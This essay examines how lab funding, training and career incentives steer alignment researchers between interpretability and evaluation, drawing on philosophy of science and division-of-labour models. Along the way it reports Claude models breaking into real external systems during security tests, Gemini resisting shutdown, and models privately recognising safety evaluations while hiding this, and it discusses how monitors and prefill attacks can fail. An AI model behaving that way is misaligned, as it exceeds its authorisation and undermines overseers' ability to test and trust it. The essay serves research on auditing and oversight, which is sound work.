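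The career argument would be stronger if data showed that former interpretability fellows moved into product engineering more often than equally skilled evaluation fellows. For now, evaluation is arguably the more commercial of the two fields, because a lab needs it to release a product. One sceptic in the discussion agreed that a high share of what labs call safety research serves commercial ends, but guessed that direct commercial value pays for less than half of the lab work aimed at preventing an AI takeover.

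Lab leaders also give safety reasons for funding interpretability. In 2025 Amodei argued that people had only vague theoretical arguments about deception and power-seeking, without solid real-world evidence, because nobody could catch a model having deceitful thoughts. The models' actions in the incidents of 2026 have since provided plenty of evidence that models can do serious harm without permission. It is still harder to tell from the outside whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

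### How labs steer outsiders

Labs influence many researchers who don't work for them. Their papers average 3.5 times as many citations as papers from the universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample, so a newcomer who reads the best-known work is likely to learn what labs consider important. If she hopes to work at a lab, she also has a reason to choose a project that its staff will recognise. A fellowship with a lab mentor strengthens this influence.

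Contracts mostly favour evaluation. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a network of outside experts who try to make its models misbehave, rewards for people who report security flaws, and joint work on risk assessment with METR and Apollo Research. These programmes create jobs for people who test behaviour. An independent interpretability group has less to sell to a lab that already employs interpretability researchers and can't easily let outsiders handle its weights.

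Paid evaluators also depend on the labs that hire them. Delaney and colleagues compare them to accountants, who have sometimes been too lenient with the companies they audited. If labs prefer to work with groups whose tests are easier to pass, strict groups will lose business even if nobody asks them to lower their standards. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluation no matter how much the labs spend on it.

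Labs also control outsiders' access to model weights, records of how people use the models, internal reports of safety failures and fine-tuning data. Strauss and colleagues describe academic partnerships as tightly constrained, with companies often having to approve publication. They suggest giving accredited researchers privacy-protected samples of usage records and giving auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for companies that share data. An evaluator could then check whether a honeypot resembles real use by comparing it with what users actually ask for.

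Applicants can influence labs in return. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that many candidates have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent. Similarly, if applicants praise interpretability because they think a lab wants to hear it, the lab may conclude that it needs a larger interpretability team to attract good people.

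### Moving staff by decision

A lab can also redirect its own researchers much faster than a foundation can redirect academics. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the second group includes some senior technical leaders. Amodei said the delay was a precaution rather than a response to any particular incident.

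OpenAI's pause had a similar effect. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements. A researcher whose project has stopped has a strong reason to help make the runs safe enough to restart.

The biomedical scientists in Myers's study wanted about four times the funding for a fairly small change of topic. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, keep their jobs, colleagues and computing resources when they move, and the company absorbs much of the disruption by accepting a delay. So a change that looks too difficult to an individual may be manageable for an employer that badly wants it.

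The transfer doesn't reveal which programme Anthropic's leaders think is better, because the announcement gives no separate figures for interpretability and evaluation, and much of the security work belongs to neither. The transfer also reveals little about what the employees think, because managers made the decision. Even when a lab has 100 people in its safety teams, that number may reflect only one executive's judgement.

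For the same reason, the transfer could be useful to someone studying these influences. Most researchers in interpretability or evaluation chose their field, so their enthusiasm may have come before the job. If Anthropic had asked the transferred staff beforehand which programme they thought was more valuable, and asked again after two years, it could see whether each group had come to favour the programme it was assigned to. Managers presumably matched people to projects by skill, so the assignments weren't random, but skill alone would have difficulty explaining such a change in both groups.

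## Two interpretability teams that changed direction

Unlike the transferred employees, two interpretability teams have published their own reasons for changing direction. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team reported a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Both teams had research results to respond to and an employer with its own needs, so their explanations are useful for trying to distinguish the influence of evidence from that of circumstances.

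### Google DeepMind's rules for choosing projects

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it hoped would make any activation interpretable. It cut back on this work when SAEs did poorly on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) sets out a policy the team based on that experience.

A focused project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would directly help advanced AI go well, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Researchers then choose a proxy task and ask whether success on it would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. Discovering an aim that another group has hidden in a model passes this test, but lowering an SAE's reconstruction error does not, because the team sees no clear goal that this would serve.

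Under the policy, researchers also try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes, reading the chain of thought, and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply for it). They develop something more elaborate only if these fail. The team followed this rule when it investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown, because white-box methods require a lot of resources to apply to a frontier model.

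Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the end of the period, the researcher tries to show that her findings help with a proxy task, which she may choose after exploring. If she can't find such a task, the team advises her to extend the project once at most. The team also prefers exploration in settings that resemble future systems, and it asks for a stronger justification from anyone who studies toy models, very small language models or models with planted flaws.

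Much of the team's work still uses model internals. It wants to determine whether a model that did something harmful was malicious or confused, and to build monitoring probes that use little compute. It is also interested in changing what a model learns by removing unwanted concepts from its activations during training. But it has also had language models search the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour, which doesn't require looking inside Gemini. Nanda and colleagues accept that the team's work is broader than mechanistic interpretability and don't much care what people call it.

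### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team's priorities changed substantially over the previous year. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

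One reason is that reading a model's outputs may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Incidents are another reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity.

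Anthropic could find these incidents by searching text. Explaining them is harder, because it matters whether a model believed its targets were real, and the model may not have written that down. Lindsey calls such questions natural for interpretability. He also mentions a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public, and a wish to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

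The team's results also influenced its change of direction. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks tractable. The team had earlier built attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to an answer. These gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then captured a small fraction of the mechanism.

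*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way of translating activations. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. SAE researchers had a similar problem, but this time the developers also tested the tool on an auditing task. Agents using it did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without that model's training data.

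Anthropic used these translations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one scenario, the model refused to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, and gave an ethical reason. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translation of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), the translations showed the model recognising tests more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of the 16 it almost never said so. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own remarks had alerted Anthropic to the problem. If the translations are right, auditors who read only what Opus 4.6 wrote would have had much less warning.

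Anthropic's shift should therefore count as a change within interpretability rather than a move to evaluation. Lindsey's argument about monitoring implies that white-box methods are more urgent, because they may be needed most where black-box methods stop working. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. DeepMind's policy goes further towards evaluation, since its researchers may finish a project without looking inside the model.

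### What kinds of reasons the teams gave

| Kind of reason | Google DeepMind's team | Anthropic's team | Is it evidence about the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results about the methods | SAEs did poorly on practical tasks; near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off | A full account of mechanisms proved difficult; translating activations looked tractable | Yes |
| Changes in the models | Hypothetical safety problems became real; tools built for a single pass through the network did not suit long reasoning | Models can do more reasoning without writing it down; some have broken into real systems | Yes |
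| Beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive | Plausibly soon, and the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's | The horizon of 6 to 18 months suggests some urgency | Yes, as far as the forecast rests on evidence |
| Skills and access | Experience with internals and with testing hypotheses; access to Gemini and its training transcripts | Expertise in what a model was "thinking"; access to Claude's activations and incident records | Yes, for that team |
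| Employer's needs | Interest in methods that engineers use in production | Investigating incidents, explaining them publicly and monitoring deployed models | Partly |

Beliefs about timing can change the choice even if nobody learns anything new about the methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full reverse-engineering would take five years, would have a 20% chance of success and would be worth 10 units of safety if it succeeded in time. A series of shorter projects is worth 1 unit for certain. If p is the probability that dangerous AI takes more than five years to arrive, the ambitious plan is worth

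10 × 0.2 × p = 2p

The ambitious plan is the better choice only if p is above 0.5. A researcher who lowers p from 0.6 to 0.3 should switch, because the plan's value falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Her switch is a response to evidence if she changed her forecast after seeing how fast models were improving, but it is at least partly due to a non-evidential influence if she picked the forecast up from colleagues. Short timelines don't automatically favour pragmatic interpretability. One reader of the DeepMind post thought they were a reason for researchers to consider moving into activism and policy to gain more time.

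Skills and access are easier to classify because they are part of comparative advantage. Few outsiders could examine Claude's activations during an incident, so Anthropic's team may do more good by doing that than by working on a problem any university group could study. The team should still consider whether it overrates this kind of work because it is good at it.

The incidents are the hardest to classify. When a model breaks into another organisation's systems, everyone learns something about the risk from AI, and a researcher with no connection to the company could reasonably decide to study it. But the company also has to tell the victims what happened, reassure customers and regulators, and prevent a recurrence. It would have to do most of this even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment from the incident.

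Concern about risk and the company's needs would sometimes lead a team to study different problems, which helps to tell the two motives apart. A chatbot that insults a celebrity embarrasses its developer but reveals little about catastrophic risk, so if an interpretability team spent months on that, the company's needs would be the likely explanation. A model that recognises tests without saying so causes no public embarrassment until somebody finds out. The team's work on unwritten reasoning is therefore somewhat better evidence of concern about risk than its work on public incidents, though it isn't conclusive, because the company needs monitoring as well. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses how a significant algorithmic advance would affect monitorability before using it in training.

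The employer's needs may also influence what investigators conclude. A company would usually rather hear that its model was confused than that it was malicious. To its credit, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in the four incidents misaligned and did not blame everything on the misconfiguration, though it also found no attempt at concealment. An outside team with the same access would be better placed to make that judgement.

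### If the results or the employer had been different

One can test for non-evidential influences by imagining that each team's earlier results had been better, or that the team had worked at a university.

The DeepMind team would probably have continued its SAE research for longer if SAE probes had performed better on unfamiliar data, as it had predicted they would. The team says it would have struggled to decide with any confidence without the practical tests. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers across the field gave up hope of one complete technique after similar disappointments.

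People had argued for a more practical approach before these disappointments. In the 2023 online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant urged Nanda to favour work that was immediately useful, partly because a field is healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways. The participant also supported direct tests of the field's most ambitious hopes, but not efforts to extend mediocre results to bigger models. Nanda's team continued with SAEs through much of 2024 and changed direction after the practical tests, which suggests that the results caused the change. But the argument may already have been good enough in 2023, and the team's taste for elaborate methods may have delayed the change.

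Anthropic's team would probably have changed some of its work even if its results had been better. If attribution graphs had explained nearly every prompt, models would still have broken into real systems, and their written reasoning would still have become less informative. The team would have had good reason to work on both problems, but it might have used its graphs to study them. Its results therefore seem to explain its choice of tools better than its choice of problems.

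A university team could have reached many of DeepMind's conclusions. The SAE tests used open-weight models, and the simple methods that DeepMind recommends need less computing power than elaborate ones. One researcher outside DeepMind's team said he had argued for a similar move almost a year earlier. But a university team could not have read the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training. Its students might also have been reluctant to stop after rewording a prompt, because they would have needed a new method in order to publish.

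Anthropic's plan depends more on where its researchers work. A university group could have read about the decline in monitorability and studied it in open-weight models, but it couldn't have investigated the incidents from the inside or run monitors on Claude. At a university, the same researchers might well have agreed that these problems were urgent and still worked on something else.

Goodfire is a rough comparison, because its researchers knew about the same disappointing results but worked for a different employer. In October 2026, Cammarata concluded that the field had gone wrong when it turned from studying a network's own neurons to extracting hypothetical features. Cammarata proposes going back to the neurons, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. So two groups of experts responded to the failure of SAEs by moving in nearly opposite directions. Part of the difference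 is explained by Cammarata's new results, which were of a different kind. But Goodfire also sells interpretability, and Cammarata helped establish the neuron-by-neuron approach years ago.

The DeepMind and Anthropic teams did not decide in favor of pragmatism independently. Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post and explained how his approach differed. The post's motivating example is the steering experiment his team ran on Sonnet 4.5. Kantamneni and Engels, who led the critical study of SAE probes, later worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind respectively. The two teams may agree because they have seen the same good evidence, but their agreement is weaker support for pragmatism than it would be if they had had no contact.

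We can't tell from the published explanations how much each reason mattered. The teams wrote them after changing direction, for readers they hoped to persuade, and a company's researchers are unlikely to announce that they changed course because a manager wanted more help with releases. The DeepMind team is fairly open about the difference between what caused the change and what justifies it. It describes the developments that led to the change, then adds that it now thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have more impact. That may be a good reason to continue, but it can't have prompted the change. The published accounts may also be unrepresentative, since most people pivot quietly, as Hendrycks remarked when he thanked Nanda for the post.

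Later decisions could provide better evidence than the explanations do. If future models reason more openly and Anthropic's team then moves people away from monitoring model activations, the decline in monitorability was probably an important reason for its change of direction. If the team keeps the same priorities because the company has come to rely on its monitors, the company's needs probably matter more than they seemed to. Records of the projects each team considered and rejected would also help.

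### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Some researchers worry that proxy tasks are too narrow to capture what interpretability is for. If prompting does as well as studying the model's internals on every task researchers can measure today, a team that always uses whatever works may stop doing research whose main benefit is understanding.

The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model behaves as it does can make a prediction that would be surprising if she were wrong, and then check it. The team insists on comparisons with simple baselines mainly when someone offers a new method. For an explanation, the team asks for successful predictions and some relevance to safety.

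This is a reasonable answer for explanations, but it doesn't fully protect methods that people might need later. One commenter gave the example of prefilling, which works on current models partly because they don't check for it. More capable models will probably resist it. The commenter suggested teaching a test model about prefill attacks, then seeing whether white-box tools did better. Nanda agreed that an artificial model can test a narrow prediction like this, but he prefers real models where possible and doubts that open-ended exploration of artificial ones would reveal much that generalises. The commenter's experiment seems more useful for deciding which tools to develop for future models than another comparison on models that prefilling still works on.

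Ngo objects to the short time limits. He thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest ones will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained the practical benefits of their theories before working them out, especially if they had considered only plans likely to bring benefits within ten years. Another commenter is wary of this defence because curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

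The DeepMind team concedes that basic science may produce more of the rare, very large successes. It describes the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, and accepts that some work, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer. In its experience, researchers more often persist too long than give up too early. A reader proposed an exception for researchers who can explain why their problem has no good proxy task and why it is worth pursuing anyway. That seems fair, though the reader admitted that such arguments are harder to get right and harder for others to check.

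AI Frontiers considers large models too big to explain completely, and points out that people can't spell out how they make many of their own decisions either. If complete explanations are impossible, a team loses little by setting a time limit on the search for them, but it could lose a great deal if Cammarata is right that most neurons are understandable.

Lindsey's practice is some evidence for looser rules. By DeepMind's account, his team picks an interesting question, experiments freely until it understands what is going on, and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. He is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind illustrates its approach with that team's Sonnet 4.5 result. Nanda and colleagues think the team is unusually successful at exploration and has good reason to relax their limits, but they don't expect this to be true of most readers.

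Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They recommend pragmatism to the typical interpretability researcher because they think basic science already attracts too many people. They based that advice on how researchers were divided between the two kinds of work in December 2025. Since then, Anthropic's team has also shifted towards nearer-term work, and Schmidt Sciences has offered grants for methods that outperform black-box baselines. The case for the advice weakens as more people follow it, so a newcomer should find out how many researchers still do basic science before following it.

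## What a researcher and a field should do about these influences

Suppose a newcomer with a physics degree learns that interpretability mentors favour mathematical applicants and that many people in the field like elegant methods. She may start to suspect that she prefers interpretability more because of her degree than because of any result she has read. She then has to decide whether to trust that preference less, and whether to work on something else. Philosophers have written mostly about the first decision, and their favourite example comes from their own profession.

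### When a belief has an irrelevant cause

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses a case that troubled the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He thought them equally good, but Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean. The truth of a synthetic statement, such as "some bachelors own cats", also depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments, so Cohen seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

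The physicist's belief that interpretability will do more for safety than evaluation looks similar. It is about the programmes in general. Comparative advantage doesn't raise the same puzzle, because a physicist and a security engineer can both be right that they each do more good in the work they already know.

A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who thinks a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Some of the physicist's training is likewise both a cause and a reason. If her courses taught her that people have often found simple laws behind complicated behaviour, she has some evidence, though not much, that researchers can find order inside a neural network. Her habits, her friends and her pride in her mathematics also influence her, but they are not evidence that researchers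 can find it.

According to Vavova, White thinks that learning about an irrelevant cause should trouble us only because it draws attention to disagreement. On this view the physicist can ignore her degree and look at who disagrees with her. If security engineers who had read the same audits also favoured interpretability, her training would give her no reason for doubt. If they favour evaluation and are as well informed as she is, their disagreement was already a reason for doubt before she considered her training. Vavova replies that people can share a bias without disagreeing about anything, as they might if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. Similarly, if most alignment researchers learned the subject from the same few mentors and forums, their agreement wouldn't be very reassuring.

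Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, would ask the physicist whether her training has made her break her own standards of reasoning. He compares the problem to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair a pilot's judgement at high altitude while leaving her confident. If a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk, she should become much less confident in the calculation, even if she did it perfectly.

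The physicist would be in the pilot's position if she demanded a control group from evaluators but accepted a steering demonstration such as Golden Gate Claude without one. But physics may instead have taught her to count only a mechanism as an explanation. Elga thinks she can keep her confidence if she applies that standard consistently, even though another degree would have given her a different one. This may unsettle her, but in his view it only reminds her of the general sceptical worry that anyone's standards could be wrong.

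Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, disagrees. He asks us to imagine that there are many consistent sets of standards, only one of them correct, and that God has given us ours. We would be more comfortable if God had chosen the correct set out of kindness than if he had tossed coins, although we couldn't independently prove that ours were right in either case. Schechter thinks this is because we could explain why we were right if God had chosen out of kindness, but not if he had tossed coins. Without such an explanation, we should often become less confident, even if we have followed our own standards perfectly.

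This seems the better view for alignment. Experiments corrected the physicist's mistakes throughout her training, which explains why she is reliable about physics. Nobody has yet had comparable feedback on which research prevents disasters with advanced AI, so there is no similar reason to expect a physicist's sense of a good explanation to help her predict that.

Vavova's more general test is that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it. In her example, you take part in an experiment, and the data convince you that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they subliminally primed half the participants to find the data convincing. You now know there is a 50% chance that they tampered with your judgement,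 and you can't reassure yourself by saying that pet therapy does work and that you were lucky to see it.

Cohen was in a similar position because he thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. If so, at least one of them was leading its students into error, and it could have been his. He would have had less to worry about if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was dull, since Harvard's students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly.

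To apply the test to alignment, imagine 100 physicists and 100 security engineers who have read the same papers. Eighty of the physicists think interpretability is the better programme, and 80 of the engineers think evaluation is. Whichever answer is right, half of the 200 people have it. A physicist who wants to stay confident needs a reason to trust physicists more on this question, and the reason can't be that interpretability is better. She could reasonably give physicists' opinion more weight if, for example, they had a better record than engineers of predicting how SAEs would perform on practical tasks.

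Without such a record, she should lower her confidence, but perhaps not by much. If the results have left her 75% sure that interpretability is better, and she decides there is a one in three chance that her training made her reading of them worthless, the drop depends on how sure she would be without them. If that is 50%, her confidence should fall to about 67%, a difference too small to change most career decisions.

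Some philosophers see even less reason for concern. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot calls Cohen's argument against keeping the beliefs we were brought up with fallacious. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, takes a middle position that suits the physicist well. In what he calls grey cases, an influence is worrying enough to give someone a reason to investigate, but not enough to make her give up the belief. If a historian hears that forgers have replaced documents in one of her city's 800 libraries, she needn't abandon her conclusions, but she has a good reason to phone the library she used.

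Yarandi suggests trying to find out how strong the influence is, gathering more evidence about the question itself, or trying to convince a neutral person. The physicist could ask a friend to remove the names of tools and labs from 20 summaries of results and, where the text allows it, swap the labels "interpretability" and "evaluation" on half of them before she rates them. If her ratings follow the labels, she has evidence that the labels influence her judgment. She could also explain her case for interpretability to a psychologist or an economist who hasn't chosen a side. Yarandi doesn't think she would be at fault if she skipped all this, but an afternoon of checking is little time for someone about to spend ten years on a programme.

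### Working on a programme without believing in it

A researcher's decision about what to work on depends only partly on which programme she believes is better. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain that scientists should accept a theory if the evidence entitles them to treat it as true, and pursue it if it deserves more work. A scientist may reasonably pursue an idea because of an analogy or a hunch far too weak to justify accepting it. She can also think that two rival ideas both deserve pursuit, even though she can't accept both.

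Duerr and Fischer compare pursuing a research project to making an investment, where one weighs the likely gain in knowledge against the resources required. If two projects would probably yield the same gain, the one that takes less effort is more worth pursuing. A physicist's mathematical training makes interpretability work easier for her, which gives her a reason to pursue it but not a reason to accept that it is the better programme.

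The safest choice for alignment researchers is to design projects that will be informative whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not the particle existed. Similarly, Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been informative even if no misconduct had appeared, because that result would have made the model's clean record more believable.

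It is harder to say how promising a whole programme is. Laudan suggested pursuing the research tradition with the highest rate of progress, which he measured by how effectively its theories solve problems over time. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this test in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, using the example of cognitive science, whose prospects people were then debating. One difficulty is that the rate of progress depends on what counts as a solved problem. SAE research was progressing quickly in 2024 if accurate reconstruction counts, but hardly at all if only success on practical safety tasks does.

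Other reasons for pursuit don't depend on past success. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, mentions that a theory may be easy to test, come with a useful analogy, or suggest new experiments. These can make a theory worth pursuing even when the evidence favours a rival. Fleisher's example is Barry Marshall, who drank a broth of bacteria to show that they cause stomach disease, which most doctors then blamed on stress and acid. Marshall was right, but the experiment would have been worth doing even if his theory had been unlikely.

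So a non-evidential influence may be harmless when a researcher decides what to work on, yet still distort their belief about which programme is better. The work itself can add to the distortion. *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003) points out that scientists not only assign probabilities to theories but also build projects on the ones they favour, praise them in lectures and disparage the alternatives. Someone who spends years arguing for interpretability in grant proposals will probably find the argument more convincing by the end.

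Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) found experimental evidence that effort can change opinions. They randomly assigned women students to an embarrassing test, a mild one or no test before joining a discussion group. All the students then listened to the same dull recording of a discussion, and those who had taken the embarrassing test liked the recording most. A doctorate is very different from an hour in a psychology laboratory, but it takes much more effort.

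The distortion matters most when the researcher makes decisions for other people. Someone who believes in interpretability and works on it may be in the right job even if her belief is distorted. But if she later reviews proposals for a funder or advises a lab on which team to close, she needs an accurate view of both interpretability and evaluation work.

A researcher could try to keep her advocacy separate from her beliefs. Fleisher argues in *Rational Endorsement* that research benefits from committed advocates, but that the attitude they should take to their own theories during an inquiry is endorsement, which is distinct from belief. A barrister similarly argues a client's case without having to believe it. It would help her to record, before starting a project and each year afterwards, how likely she thinks it is that interpretability is the better programme. If her estimate keeps rising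 and she can't name the results that raised it, doing the work has probably changed her mind without giving her any evidence.

### Ten researchers and two programmes

If all the researchers in a field judge the evidence correctly and work on whichever programme it favours, they will all work on the same one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that a community can do better when some of its members work on the less promising approach, and that vanity and ambition may lead them to do so.

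Suppose ten researchers can each work on one of two programmes that succeed or fail independently. With n workers, the better programme succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and the worse one with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ). The figures 0.6 and 0.4 are the most that each programme can achieve with unlimited staff, and every extra worker closes 30% of the remaining gap. If n people work on the better programme and the other 10 − n on the worse one, the probability that at least one succeeds is

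P = 1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ)] × [1 − 0.4(1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ)]

| Workers on the better programme | Workers on the worse programme | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.627 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.666 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.389 |

Sending all ten workers to the better programme gives a 58% chance of success, while a split of 6 to 4 gives 67%. The tenth worker would raise the chance by only 0.7 percentage points if she joined the other nine on the better programme, but by 5.1 points if she went to the empty one. A researcher can therefore believe that interpretability is the better programme and still do more good in evaluation, or the reverse.

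Kitcher's ambitious scientists reach nearly the same split, though none of them is trying to help the community. Suppose everyone in a successful programme has an equal chance of winning its prize. If all ten work in the better programme, each has a 5.8% chance, and the first to leave for the other would have a 12% chance. People keep leaving until the split is 7 to 3, when nobody can gain by moving. The community's chance of success is then 67%, just below the best possible.

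Michael Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that giving the first discoverer nearly all the credit leads scientists to divide themselves among rival programmes in a way that serves society well. The second team to make a discovery adds little, so it makes sense that it gets little reward. The argument is less reassuring for alignment, where a second team that confirms a safety result adds a lot. Giving nearly all the credit to the first team may be one reason Navaie's pilot study found no independent replications.

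Researchers who want only to reduce risk could reach the 6 to 4 split without any prize if they knew how many others worked on each programme, but they can't easily find this out at present. A yearly public count of researchers by programme, with a clear rule for mixed cases, would take little effort and would help newcomers and funders.

Non-evidential influences can also produce a good split. If each of the ten researchers chooses by tossing her own coin, their chance of success averages 65%, compared with 58% if they all follow the evidence to the better programme. If one coin toss decides for all ten, the average is 49%, because half the time they all end up in the worse programme.

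Differences in training partly cancel out across the field, since physicists and security engineers lean in different directions. Other influences tend to push many people the same way. Every frontier lab has to test its models before release, funders ask some of the same advisers, and much of the field reads the same forums. A newcomer whose background draws her towards interpretability may be useful to the field even if her reasons are poor, as long as the shared influences are drawing most people towards evaluation.

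The example depends on its assumptions. If the worse programme could never have more than a 5% chance of success, all ten should work on the better one. Splitting up would also be a mistake if a programme needed at least eight people to achieve anything. If interpretability and evaluation would both fail against the same very deceptive model, having two programmes would protect the field less than the table suggests. But having both could also be worth more than the table suggests, because some work, such as the Sonnet audit, needs both.

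### Bad luck that everyone hears about

A field that starts with a good split of researchers between methods can lose it when news of a disappointing result spreads. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Kevin Zollman (2010) simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, using whichever looks better based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. When all the scientists shared results with each other, the community settled on a method faster but chose the worse one more often.

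Bad luck in early trials can lead a field to abandon the better method. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and an established one is known to work 50% of the time. In ten trials, there is a 17% chance that the new method will work four times or fewer and so look worse. If everyone hears about the trials and abandons the new method, nobody will produce the results that would correct the mistake. Some people will still be working on it when better results arrive if the early results spread slowly.

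Zollman's historical example is the disease that Marshall studied. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers stopped looking until Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea that bacteria cause the disease in the 1980s. Stubborn scientists could have kept the search going, and strong initial opinions also preserved diversity in Zollman's simulations. But when he combined stubbornness with poor communication, some scientists stuck to the worse method for far too long.

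*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tested how general the result was and found that slower communication helps only when the problem is hard. In the simulations, that means few scientists, small experiments and two methods that are almost equally good. In the previous example, running 100 trials instead of ten cuts the chance that the new method looks worse from 17% to under 2%, so there is much less bad luck to protect against.

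Parts of alignment do meet these conditions. Only a handful of teams can test a white-box tool on a frontier model, and four teams played the best-known auditing game. But AI agents can now repeat an audit hundreds of times, which makes misleading results less likely. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years also have little time for slower communication. It would be better to publish disappointing results quickly and pay a few good people to keep working on the approach anyway. Goodfire's investors are already funding something like this in the company's return to single neurons.

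### Remedies

The influences to worry about are those that pull most of the field the same way or stop researchers from noticing when they are wrong. Influences that pull researchers in different directions may need no remedy.

Attachment to one's programme is an influence of the second kind. An obvious response is to agree in advance what result would change one's mind. An interpretability researcher might write that she will spend half her time on evaluation if, by the end of next year, no white-box tool beats the best black-box tool by five percentage points at finding behaviour nobody planted. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration works similarly for single projects.

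There is some evidence from psychology that early commitments make a difference. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference. A journal that published alignment studies on these terms would also help the student whose method fails after six months of work.

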